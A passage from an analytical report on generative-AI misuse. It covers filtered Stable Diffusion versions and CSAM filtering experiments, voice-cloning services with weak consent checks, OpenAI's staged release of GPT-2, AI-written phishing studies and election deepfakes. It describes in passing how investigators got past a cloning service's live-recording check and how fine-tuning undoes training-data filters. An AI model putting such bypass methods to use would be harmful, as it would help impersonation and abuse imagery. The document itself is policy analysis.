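Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, this time using LAION's scores to remove adult content from the training data. Users protested, and Fortune (2022) reported accusations of censorship. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* quotes a moderator of a group for AI-made erotica, who argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing what the artist wants.

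Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, replied that people who wanted sexual content could add it by fine-tuning, and that no critic had explained why it would make sense to publish a model that had learned from both sexual content and images of children. His second point was a good one, and it applied equally to the versions his company had helped release over the previous three months. It was based on what the training data contained, which the developers had known when they trained those versions.

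Users of version 2.0 also complained that adding an artist's name to a prompt no longer had the same effect, and many assumed that Stability AI had removed that artist's work. The Decoder reported that the company had not selectively removed artists. Version 2.0 had a different text encoder, the part of the model that converts a prompt into numbers that guide the picture, and a new encoder may represent a name differently. The new version was also worse at depicting celebrities. Fortune wrote that it was reasonable to assume the changes affecting artists and celebrities were meant to reduce legal risk.

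Stability AI released the next major version, SDXL, in July 2023 without disclosing in its technical report whether the training data included sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues think the company had gone back to training on such content after the backlash, which they infer from people again using the model heavily for it. In December 2023, however, the company told the Associated Press that it hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion and that its filters kept "unsafe content from reaching the models". Both could be true if the company had kept a filter but narrowed it to the most extreme material. Outsiders can't tell without a published description of the data.

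### Comparing the versions

The three generations provide a rough natural experiment. Kamachee and colleagues searched the model-sharing site Civitai for altered models that users had built on each generation, and compared the number tagged for sexual content with the number of others. The last column below gives the approximate number of other models, which is the first count divided by the ratio.

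| Version | First released | Sexual content in training data | Models tagged as sexual | Ratio of sexual to other models | Other models (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | August 2022 | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| 2.x | November 2022 | Filtered with LAION's scores | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 | 27,600 |

The contrast was even larger in searches for images. Three search terms for nudity and sexual content returned at least 179,345 results for 1.x, at least 300,000 for SDXL and 128 for 2.x. The first two numbers are minimums because Civitai stops counting at 100,000 results per search.

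Most of the drop in sexual models, from 37,075 for Stable Diffusion 1.x to 186 for 2.x, reflects the general unpopularity of 2.x rather than filtering. Sexual models were about 200 times rarer for 2.x than for 1.x, but other models were also about 80 times rarer. The ratio of sexual to other models, which accounts for this unpopularity, fell by a little more than half, from 0.49 to about 0.2. If it had stayed at 0.49, there would have been about 456 sexual models for 2.x instead of 186, alongside the 930 or so others.

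The ratio may understate the effect of filtering, because some people seem to have abandoned 2.x over its lack of sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues quote one Reddit user who gave this reason. Others may have left because of the new text encoder or how 2.x handled celebrities and artists' names, and the counts don't distinguish between these groups. The late arrival of 2.x, after users had already built tools around 1.x, is a less convincing explanation, because SDXL arrived even later and attracted tens of thousands of models.

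People who wanted sexual images also did not need 2.x, because they could keep using 1.x, which was free and already worked. The figures therefore reflect competition between a filtered model and an unfiltered one. If every open model in 2022 had been filtered, more people would presumably have put effort into fine-tuning, and the number for 2.x would have been higher. Because 1.x was already in circulation, filtering 2.x could do little to reduce the total amount of abuse.

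The counts also cover all kinds of sexual content, including cartoons and pictures of invented adults. Kamachee and colleagues use them as a proxy for NCII, partly because searching for NCII itself would raise ethical and legal problems. The proxy is reasonable for comparing what the models can do, but it does not measure the number of victims. Together, the figures are good evidence that filtering made a model less attractive for sexual uses, but much weaker evidence of how much abuse it prevented.

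### How much protection filtering gives

A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with the same design as Stable Diffusion 1.x. One model in each pair learned from a full set of pictures, and the other from the same set after a program had removed pictures of children. The researchers used sets of 2.3 million and 34 million pictures. They removed only pictures of children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct", and because a model needs to learn both concepts to combine them.

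Finding the pictures of children was hard. The best of more than twenty automated methods tested found 94% of them, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. In a collection of billions, missing 6% would leave millions of pictures of children in the data.

Making abuse images would have been illegal and wrong, so the researchers tested whether each model could produce a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses. They measured difficulty by the number of attempts a user would need for a 95% chance of at least one success. The filtered model trained on the smaller set required 12 attempts, which corresponds to a success rate of about 23% per attempt. The one trained on the larger set required 9. An automated search for better prompts reduced these numbers to 9 and 7.

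With the filter, raters were less confident that the pictures showed a child with glasses, and the children looked about seven years older on average than those from the unfiltered models. But this is a small obstacle for a user who can try a dozen times in a few minutes. Fine-tuning on pictures of children removed nearly all the remaining difficulty, although the children still looked about three years older. When the researchers used a few photographs to teach the models to depict a particular child, they found no significant difference between the filtered and unfiltered versions.

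These results might only show that the filter was imperfect, so Creţu and colleagues also simulated a perfect one. They chose a cartoon character, the Pokémon Sprigatito, that first appeared after an existing Stable Diffusion model was trained, so the training data could not have included it. The model could not draw the character from any prompt they tried. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection to a hosted model and none to one with open weights.

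"None" is too strong if it covers everyone who might misuse a model. The experiment measures what someone willing to fine-tune can achieve, while the Civitai figures reflect what large numbers of people bothered to do. Kamachee and colleagues argue that many people who make NCII are unskilled teenagers, and an extra step may stop some of them. It will stop fewer if someone else fine-tunes the model and shares it. Thorn similarly argues that Stable Diffusion 1.5 needed cleaner data, but that this would have had limited effect unless the hobbyists who trained the model further had been equally careful.

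Filtering had modest side effects. In one of the two sets, removing pictures of children also removed most pictures of playgrounds, so the model had more trouble drawing a playground. Filtered models also drew mothers as older. Removing sexual content instead would have different side effects, such as the bias against images of women that OpenAI found.

### Testing for what it is illegal to make

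Creţu and colleagues used glasses in this experiment as a substitute for CSAM, because generating CSAM is a crime where they work, even to test whether a safeguard prevents it. They acknowledge that the substitute may behave differently. For instance, their pictures all had to show faces, which abuse images might not. A developer bound by the same law can take every precaution in training a model and still be unable to check directly whether the precautions worked.

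The British government proposed to change this in November 2025 with an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for the ability to make such images. This authorisation would not protect a researcher from prosecution in another country.

The legal bar does not explain the launch of Stable Diffusion 1.x well, though it does explain some of the gaps in what developers know. A developer can check training data for CSAM by comparing hashes, without opening any images, as LAION later did. The bar also didn't prevent anyone from testing whether the model would generate nude images of fictional adults, which would have shown what it could do with a real person's likeness. Kamachee and colleagues found no public report that Stability AI had tested the model for sexual content.

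## Why did voice cloning launch without checks on consent?

The best-known voice-cloning products run on the developer's servers, and customers upload a recording of the voice they want to clone. Their developers therefore kept the control over how their models were used that Stability AI and its partners gave up when they published Stable Diffusion's weights, and they could have checked each recording before cloning it. When Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, tried six of these services in March 2025, four took the customer's word that the speaker had agreed.

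### How a few seconds of speech become a voice

Cloning a voice typically took hours of recordings, as Synced (2019) noted, because the developer had to train a new model on them. Adobe's VoCo needed twenty minutes in 2016. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, described a system from Google that needed only a few seconds. It has three neural networks, which work in sequence:

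1. A speaker encoder turns the sample into an embedding, here a list of 256 numbers that represents how the person sounds, whatever the words.
2. A speech generator takes the embedding and a written text and produces a spectrogram, a chart of how strong the sound is at each pitch from moment to moment.
3. A vocoder converts the spectrogram into sound.

Google trained the encoder on 36 million short recordings of 18,000 people to give similar embeddings to recordings of the same person and dissimilar ones to recordings of different people. To process a new sample, the encoder cuts it into overlapping windows of 0.8 seconds, computes an embedding for each and averages them. The user doesn't have to transcribe the sample or train the networks further. They can save the embedding and combine it with any text, so one short recording is enough to generate any amount of speech.

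The sample can be this short because the networks have already learned nearly everything else from other people. The speech generator learned how to pronounce text from up to 1,200 speakers, and the encoder learned from many more speakers how voices differ. A new recording only has to show where one voice lies within that range. Jia and colleagues found that copying an unfamiliar voice well depended on training the encoder on thousands of speakers. Many newer systems merge the three parts but still do most of their learning in advance.

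The clones of 2018 were recognisable but not very convincing. Listeners rated how alike two recordings sounded, from 1 to 5. In the better of two tests, clones of unfamiliar speakers scored 3.28 against real recordings of the same people. Two real recordings of one person scored 4.67, and recordings of two different people of the same sex scored 2.25. Jia and colleagues mentioned the possible misuse of impersonating people without their consent, and addressed it by verifying that the generated voices were easy to distinguish from real ones, which could be reassuring only until the quality improved.

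Google's encoder also provided most of what a consent check needs. A service can ask the speaker to read a new sentence aloud, then compare the embedding of that recording with the embedding of the uploaded sample. Recognising speakers this way was an established technique, which Google had borrowed for cloning. By 2018, developers of voice cloning therefore knew roughly how to run such a check, and they were also familiar with the idea of asking permission, which Lyrebird's rules required.

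### From a demonstration to a product

Adobe never sold VoCo, and Google trained its encoder on private recordings from its voice search, but others could still rebuild Google's method from the published description. Corentin Jemine, a student at the University of Liège, did so for his master's thesis, *Real-Time Voice Cloning* (2019), and published the code in June 2019, a year after Google's paper. According to Synced, the code could clone a voice from five seconds of audio. By September Jemine was working for Resemble AI, a Toronto company that sells voice cloning. The business press was already covering voice-cloning fraud when Fortune (2021) quoted a security specialist who called it "a natural evolution" for criminals.

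Jemine's program was free, but running it took some technical skill. ElevenLabs, a start-up founded in 2022, removed that obstacle. In January 2023 it opened a website where anyone could upload a short recording and have the copied voice read any text. Motherboard reported that within about a week people were circulating clips in which celebrities' voices appeared to read racist and violent material. ElevenLabs acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases, said it could trace any clip to the account that had made it, and asked the public which further safeguards it should add. It suggested requiring payment details or proof of identity, making customers prove their right to a voice, or reviewing every cloning request by hand. It soon limited cloning to paying customers and released a tool for recognising its own audio.

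ElevenLabs needed only days to list these measures, so a lack of known safeguards can't explain why it launched without them. Manual review would have been slow and expensive, and an identity check would have turned some customers away. But online businesses routinely ask for a card number, and ElevenLabs could have done so from the first day.

The law did not require a consent check either. Consumer Reports pointed out in *Let's stop the artificial intelligence scams!* (2025) that as late as March 2025 no US federal law specifically prohibited copying someone's voice with AI without their consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, had banned impersonating businesses and government officials, but that ban covers the fraud itself, not the sale of voice-cloning tools.

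The best-known misuse came a year after ElevenLabs opened its website. In January 2024, two days before the Democratic primary in New Hampshire, thousands of voters received an automated call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote. Pindrop, a company that detects synthetic speech, concluded that the caller had used ElevenLabs' technology, and ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for a rival candidate, admitted arranging the call and said he had wanted to draw attention to the danger of AI. The man he had paid to make the recording told NBC News that it took less than twenty minutes and cost a dollar.

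The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, fined Kramer $6 million, according to *AI can steal your voice, and there's not much you can do*, a reposted NBC News report. The company that carried the calls paid $1 million in a settlement, and neither federal penalty applied to ElevenLabs. According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams*, the FCC also outlawed AI-generated voices in scam robocalls by ruling that an existing law on artificial voices covered them. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

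### The Consumer Reports test

Consumer Reports took existing recordings of one of its employees and tried to clone the voice with products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. It chose companies that handled safety and customers' data differently, according to *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, Gradient Flow's summary of the study. It also read their privacy policies and sent them questions, which some did not answer.

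ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify asked the investigators only to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, that they had the legal right to clone the voice. According to IT Brew, Descript and Resemble AI each added a step. Descript required a recorded consent statement, but the investigators noted that someone could fake it with synthetic speech. Resemble AI required a live recording for the first clone. The investigators got past this without a live speaker, although they did not find the resulting imitation "compelling".

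The companies also knew little about who their customers were. Claburn reported for The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked for only a name and an email address. Cloning was free at those four, while ElevenLabs charged $5 and Resemble AI $1. A small fee does not deter a fraudster who hopes to steal thousands of dollars, but it usually leaves a payment record.

In its announcement, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, Consumer Reports counted four companies that had failed to take basic steps. NBC News counted five with safeguards that were easy to bypass, because it included Resemble AI. The tick boxes were only nominal safeguards. Descript and Resemble AI required extra steps, which were imperfect but made an impostor do more work and, in Resemble AI's case, apparently produced a worse clone.

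The test showed that several well-known companies would clone a voice from existing recordings without any evidence that the speaker had agreed. It covered only one voice and six companies, so it doesn't give a failure rate for the industry, and it didn't measure how often criminals used these services.

ElevenLabs responded by listing its existing safeguards. Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'* mentions customer screening, a "voice CAPTCHA" (a spoken test for customers), and a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures. The company was also adding signed data to its audio files to record where they came from. The spoken test evidently did not apply to the type of clone Consumer Reports made, and the block did not protect an employee who was not famous. ElevenLabs had therefore guarded against a repeat of the Biden call, but not against scammers who clone a private person's voice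 to call a relative.

### What Speechify changed

The most complete later evidence on any of the six companies concerns Speechify, and it comes from an advocacy group that opposes the company. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles, had tested the service and prepared the group's *Draft Complaint* (2026).

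By then Speechify displayed a script for the speaker to read, which it had not done in the test sixteen months earlier. The complaint alleges that the service never checked whether the recording matched the script, and that the only other safeguard was still a tick box. Customers could still sign up with just an email address, but cloning now required a plan advertised at $19 a month. The testers say they cloned Biden's voice from a speech and made it repeat the message from the New Hampshire robocall.

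The Consumer Federation of America made these allegations to persuade regulators to act. If they are accurate, Speechify displayed a consent script but did not verify that users read it. The complaint calls this deceptive because people who see the script will assume that the company checks the reading. Existing technology could do this check. Transcription software could compare the spoken words with the script, and a speaker encoder could compare the voices.

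### What different checks can do

The table compares the main designs with the tick box. The last column matters because most people who clone a voice may have a legitimate reason, such as correcting a mistake in their own podcast.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick box | Very little, though it records a false declaration | Anyone willing to lie | Almost none |
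| Recorded consent statement | Cloning from found recordings alone | Faked statements | The speaker has to take part |
| Live reading, matched to the sample | Most uses of someone else's recordings | Good live fakes, and speakers whom someone has tricked or pressured | The speaker has to take part and accept a biometric comparison |
| Blocked voices of public figures | Clones of the people on the list | Everyone else | Refusals for permitted uses and for people who sound similar |
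| Payment or identity check | Anonymous and casual misuse | Criminals with false or stolen details | Money and some privacy |
| Watermark | Nothing at the time of cloning, but it helps to identify the audio later | A listener with no detector, and audio from other models | Almost none |

A live reading with a voice match is the strongest of these checks against impersonating private individuals, because it tests whether the person whose voice is being cloned is taking part. It can't prove that the person understood what the clone was for. The match will also sometimes reject a genuine speaker who has a cold or a poor microphone, or accept a stranger who sounds similar.

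A live check would most disadvantage people who can no longer speak, many of whom have only old recordings of their voices. Jia and colleagues named restoring such people's voices as one of the main benefits of cloning from a short sample. A company could handle these requests by hand and ask a relative or clinic to confirm the circumstances. This would add to the company's costs, but a few difficult cases are a weak reason to let everyone else clone any voice without a check.

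Blocking a list of voices requires no extra steps from ordinary customers, and it might well have stopped the Biden robocall. It works best for politicians and celebrities, whose voices a company can collect in advance. An ordinary person would have to know about the list, apply to join it, and give the company a voice sample. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) explores retraining the model itself so that it can no longer copy the voices of people who have opted out. The paper acknowledges that this could also deny the technology to people who sound like someone who opted out, and that outsiders would need evidence that the model had lost the ability to copy those voices.

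Unlike consent checks, watermarks don't restrict whose voice can be cloned. They help only if the audio is checked for them, which won't happen during a phone call unless the network or handset does it automatically.

Two systems from late 2026 show that companies can build stronger checks into working products. HeyGen, which makes videos with synthetic presenters, requires verified consent from the person whose voice a customer clones and lets that person have the voice removed at any time, according to *HeyGen Voice* (2026). *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish speech service that requires a live reading matching the speaker for a "professional" clone, which involves training the model further on the customer's recordings, but only a statement of consent for an "instant" clone.

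Alania-2's developers list the lack of a consent check on instant cloning as a gap, along with the lack of a watermark and of a specific policy on public figures. They put the stronger check on the higher-quality clone, which would make sense if harm depended on quality, but a fraudster needs only a short call that sounds right to a frightened relative. Instant cloning also suits someone who has only a short clip from social media. The developers probably left it unchecked for convenience, since requiring a live reading would make it much slower.

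### Two developers that held back

In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that could clone a voice from fifteen seconds of speech, but did not offer it to the public. The company had been testing it with a small group of partners, whose terms required the original speaker's explicit consent and barred them from letting individual users create their own voices. Partners also had to tell listeners that the voices were artificial, and OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored its use. OpenAI argued that a broad release should come with a way to verify that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and with a list of blocked voices to protect prominent people.

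A year later, Biometric Update wrote that OpenAI and Microsoft were still keeping their cloning systems from wider release for fear of misuse. OpenAI could wait because it had other products to sell, whereas voices were ElevenLabs' main business. The delay did little to keep cloning from the public, who could buy it elsewhere, but it suggests that not everyone in the industry thought a tick box was adequate. OpenAI had publicly described a proper consent check twelve months before Consumer Reports found four services without one.

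In August 2025, Microsoft researchers published VibeVoice, an open-weight model that could generate up to ninety minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers, using a sample of each voice. They had built in an audible notice that the speech came from AI and an inaudible watermark. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft closed the project's page, saying that people had used the model in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. The licence allowed copying, and copies remained available.

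In December 2025 Microsoft released a smaller, faster VibeVoice model with a set of ready-made voices. Anyone who wanted a different voice had to contact the company. This restriction is possible because a speech generator can't copy a new person's voice without an encoder, which turns a recording into the form the generator expects. A developer can publish the generator and keep the encoder private, or run the encoder on its own servers behind a consent check. A skilled person might train a replacement encoder, but that is much harder than ignoring a notice in the licence, and researchers still get a useful model to study.

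### Open models in 2026

Other developers released the full voice-cloning ability. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a model that anyone can download and use to clone a voice from a sample. The report lists impersonation, fraud and disinformation as risks, and urges people who build products with the model to consider watermarks, consent checks and limits on deployment. Someone who downloads the model to commit fraud has no reason to follow this advice, though a responsible company may.

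*BanglaBox* (2026), which describes a voice cloning system for Bangla, goes further. Its developers watermark all the system's output and contrast their safeguards with a mere "policy disclaimer". They also list verified consent as a safeguard, but this means consent from the speakers who recorded the training data. It was right to ask those speakers, but their consent doesn't protect a person whose voice a user copies later. The two kinds of consent are easy to confuse, and a company could truthfully advertise that its training speakers consented without checking whether the people its users clone have agreed.

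Hosted services can argue that they add little marginal risk, because a consent check on their websites may only send a fraudster to a cloning model that can be downloaded. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, accepted that open-source software complicates matters but told Claburn it was still worth pressing American companies to do better. She seems right about less skilled offenders, because running a downloaded model takes more effort than opening a website and comes without a company's polished service and customer support. This case for pressing companies will weaken as open models become easier to run.

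### How much fraud involves a cloned voice?

Nobody knows the scale of voice-cloning scams. The FTC has no specific data on them, according to Axios, and the large figures often cited mostly measure something else. The table gives the main American figures for 2025, from the FTC (2026) and the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre.

| Category | Reported losses in 2025 | What it includes |
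|---|---|---|
| Imposter scams (FTC) | $3.5 billion | More than a million reports, with or without AI |
| Complaints that refer to AI (FBI) | $893 million | 22,364 complaints about any use of AI |
| Business email fraud involving AI (FBI) | Over $30 million | Generated emails and some cloned voices |
| "Distress" scams (FBI) | Over $5 million | Fraudsters who pose as a relative or friend in trouble |

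The Consumer Federation of America introduces its complaint against Speechify with the first figure. That figure includes losses to fake texts about road tolls and fake bank security alerts, and the FTC does not separate out scams that used AI or voices. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the damage done by voice cloning, but it does show how much money there is in impersonation, which is a good reason to worry about a tool that makes impersonation easier.

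Investment scams account for $632 million, or 71%, of the $893 million in AI-related losses. Some of these scams used the synthetic voices of celebrities or executives, but others used AI to write thousands of messages. Losses from distress scams, the closest match to the family emergency calls that Chesney and Citron imagined in 2018, equal about 0.6% of the AI total. The FBI describes distress scams as using voice cloning, but does not say how it established that in individual cases. Criminals were making such calls long before the technology existed, and a bad line and a sobbing voice can fool people without any AI.

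Counts of AI voice scams can be too low or too high. According to PPC Land, the FBI counts a complaint as involving AI only if the person filing it mentions AI, so it misses victims who never suspected a synthetic voice. Many victims also never report the crime. But someone who has read about cloning may assume that a convincing caller used it. In a 2023 survey of 7,000 people by the security company McAfee, cited by IT Brew, a quarter said they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Few of them probably had any way to check, and one incident could appear in several answers because the survey included acquaintances' experiences.

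Individual stories are also weak evidence that scammers used voice cloning. Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, told a Senate panel in 2023 about a call from someone who sounded like his son, crying and saying he was in jail after a car accident. Schildhorn was about to send money when his real son rang. His account is credible and shows how little time a victim has to think, but recognising a voice during a frightening call does little to establish how the caller produced it.

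The Biden robocall is much better documented because thousands of people received the same message, experts could analyse a recording, and the people who made it talked. A family that gets a single call usually has no recording to analyse. Companies that sell voice cloning as a hosted service can keep records of what their customers generate and compare them with recordings from the police. Without such comparisons, the low confirmed total is a poor measure of how much harm the missing consent checks have allowed.

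## What happened when a developer held a text generator back?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the full model because it feared people would misuse it. Over the next nine months it released GPT-2 in stages and looked for signs of harm. Stability AI and ElevenLabs later did much less before they launched, so GPT-2 is a useful example of a warning that did change a release.

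Miles Brundage, first author of the 2018 report warning of malicious uses of AI, had joined OpenAI. He and Jack Clark, a co-author of the report who also worked there, helped write OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It named four likely misuses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing.

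GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening passage coherently for a page or more, but it also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar topics like Brexit, and it did worse on technical ones.

OpenAI published only a much smaller version of the model and a technical paper, and withheld the full weights, training data and training code. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss what should happen next.

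### Nine months in four steps

At each step OpenAI released a larger version. The table lists each version's size and the credibility score that people gave its text in a survey by Cornell University, one of OpenAI's research partners.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
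| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others would publish something similar, whether anyone was misusing the smaller version, and how much demand there was for good uses. It also began sharing the unreleased versions with outside researchers, and by August it had four partners. Cornell studied whether the text could deceive people, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at extremist uses, the University of Oregon tested for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect generated text.

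In August, OpenAI reported that Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person chose which of the model's articles the readers saw, to imitate a propagandist. The result therefore measures a person and a model working together, which is probably a more realistic threat than the model alone.

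The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and showed that it could produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but judged that this was not good enough to use alone. If 100 of 10,000 posts were synthetic, for example, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would flag 95 synthetic posts and 495 written by people, so about five in six of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI thought a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more.

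OpenAI released the full model in November. It said it was more willing to do so partly because the model's credibility score was only slightly higher than the August version's, at 6.91 compared with 6.72. This argument from marginal risk depends on which earlier version is used for comparison. The rise from the May version was more than four times as large, but the August version was already public by November.

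The company also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), says staff monitored public forums and found people discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had done it. The discussion had died down by May, and those involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. This is decent evidence about amateurs but much weaker evidence about governments and professional criminals, who do not usually discuss their plans in public. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

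### The critics

Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, written the day after the announcement, Howard (2019) summarised complaints from academics who work on language that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it back only to attract press coverage. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

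Outsiders can't easily test whether OpenAI was seeking publicity, and a company can be sincerely worried and enjoy the attention too. But in its final report, OpenAI attributed the forum discussions of misuse to media coverage of the launch, so the warning had advertised the model to people who might abuse it.

The objection about open research is stronger. Withholding GPT-2 kept other researchers from checking the results. It also hindered defensive work, because detectors trained on the output of larger models are more accurate and robust. To reduce this problem, OpenAI published about 250,000 text samples for each version and setting of the model, and it cited help with detection as a reason for the final release.

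Clark answered critics that the field would one day have to handle research with much higher stakes and had no past cases to learn from. If none existed, he told MIT Technology Review, "you have to generate [your own] evidence". This justifies a trial of staged release even if GPT-2 itself was harmless, but it does not justify alarming the public about the model, which happened despite OpenAI's cautious wording.

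### Safeguards or only time?

Withholding a model works only while nobody else publishes an equivalent. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. For some months, most of the field showed restraint. Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, the Allen Institute and the University of Washington held back the largest versions of their similar model, Grover, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a version about as large as those already available. Then, in late August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-sized copy of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the original.

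*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says OpenAI hoped the delay would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adapt. The nine months produced useful research, a detector, a public description of the model's biases, and a standard agreement for sharing unreleased models, but no safeguard that would stop anyone from misusing GPT-2. The weights OpenAI published in November could be fine-tuned for propaganda, as the Middlebury study had just shown, and the detector was too inaccurate to rely on. OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings or actual misuse might change its plans, but it had not said how bad the findings would have to be.

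The pause therefore provided time and knowledge but little protection. That may have been reasonable for a weak model, since the delay also had few drawbacks. It still gave researchers far more time than the roughly two weeks that Stable Diffusion's early testers had. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests improving on OpenAI's approach by having a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that researchers need not fear losing it if they publish something unflattering.

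OpenAI changed its approach with its next model, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. In June 2020 it offered GPT-3 only as a hosted model, and developers had to apply for access. The company said that selling access would pay for research, that few organisations could run such a large model anyway, and that hosting made it easier to respond to misuse. Restricting access now served both safety and revenue, which it had not done for GPT-2. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, and a year later it opened ChatGPT to the public as a free "research preview". By then it relied on training the model to refuse harmful requests, on a safety classifier, and on its ability to close accounts.

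These measures do more than the GPT-2 pause could. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, so the refusal did not end the wider effort. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

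### Phishing

The four misuses that OpenAI named in 2019 can now be compared with what happened. For phishing, researchers have directly measured how well AI-written messages work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) divided 101 participants among four kinds of email and counted how many clicked a link.

| Who wrote the email | Share of recipients who clicked |
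|---|---|
| Control group of ordinary phishing emails | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI, fully automated | 54% |
| AI, with a person's help | 56% |

The AI system also researched each recipient online, much faster than a person could, so it took over skilled labour as Brundage and colleagues had predicted. But the groups were small. If they were about equal in size, each had about 25 people, and the true rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The experiment is good evidence that AI-written targeted emails work far better than generic ones, though it can't show that they work exactly as well as an expert's.

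Other studies found similar results. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), AI-written emails deceived 11% of 108 older volunteers. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) rated 35 AI-written emails as realistic and less suspicious than a sample of ordinary phishing emails. The more personal an AI-written email seemed, the less suspicious they found it. But these participants had been asked to judge emails, and a busy person reading an inbox may be more careless or may not open the message at all.

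Criminals had adopted the technique more slowly than the experiments might suggest. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis that attributed 4.7% of 386,000 malicious emails to AI. The true share may be higher, because well-written synthetic text is hard to recognise and the figure is two years old. Still, phishing worked before AI, and identical messages sent in the millions don't need to be well written.

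### The 2024 elections

Fear of AI-generated deception peaked before the 2024 elections. In January the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk, and said that AI was amplifying it. Six weeks before the American presidential election, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread misleading information. In *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024), Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that AI misinformation would "definitely" affect the election but that nobody knew how much. That forecast is hard to prove wrong because even a tiny effect would make it true.

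The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later examined all 78 cases of AI use that Wired had collected from elections around the world that year. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Many were openly artificial campaign material, and one candidate who had lost his voice used a clone of it to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, which included four financial scams, they estimated that a similar fake would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They also cited a count of false claims about the American election in which cheap conventional fakes, such as slowed-down video, outnumbered AI-generated ones seven to one.

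Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to demand. People mostly accept false stories that fit what they already believe, so a crude fake is good enough. AI makes a fake cheaper to produce but not to distribute. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, also found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the result of the American election. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that people had overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes.

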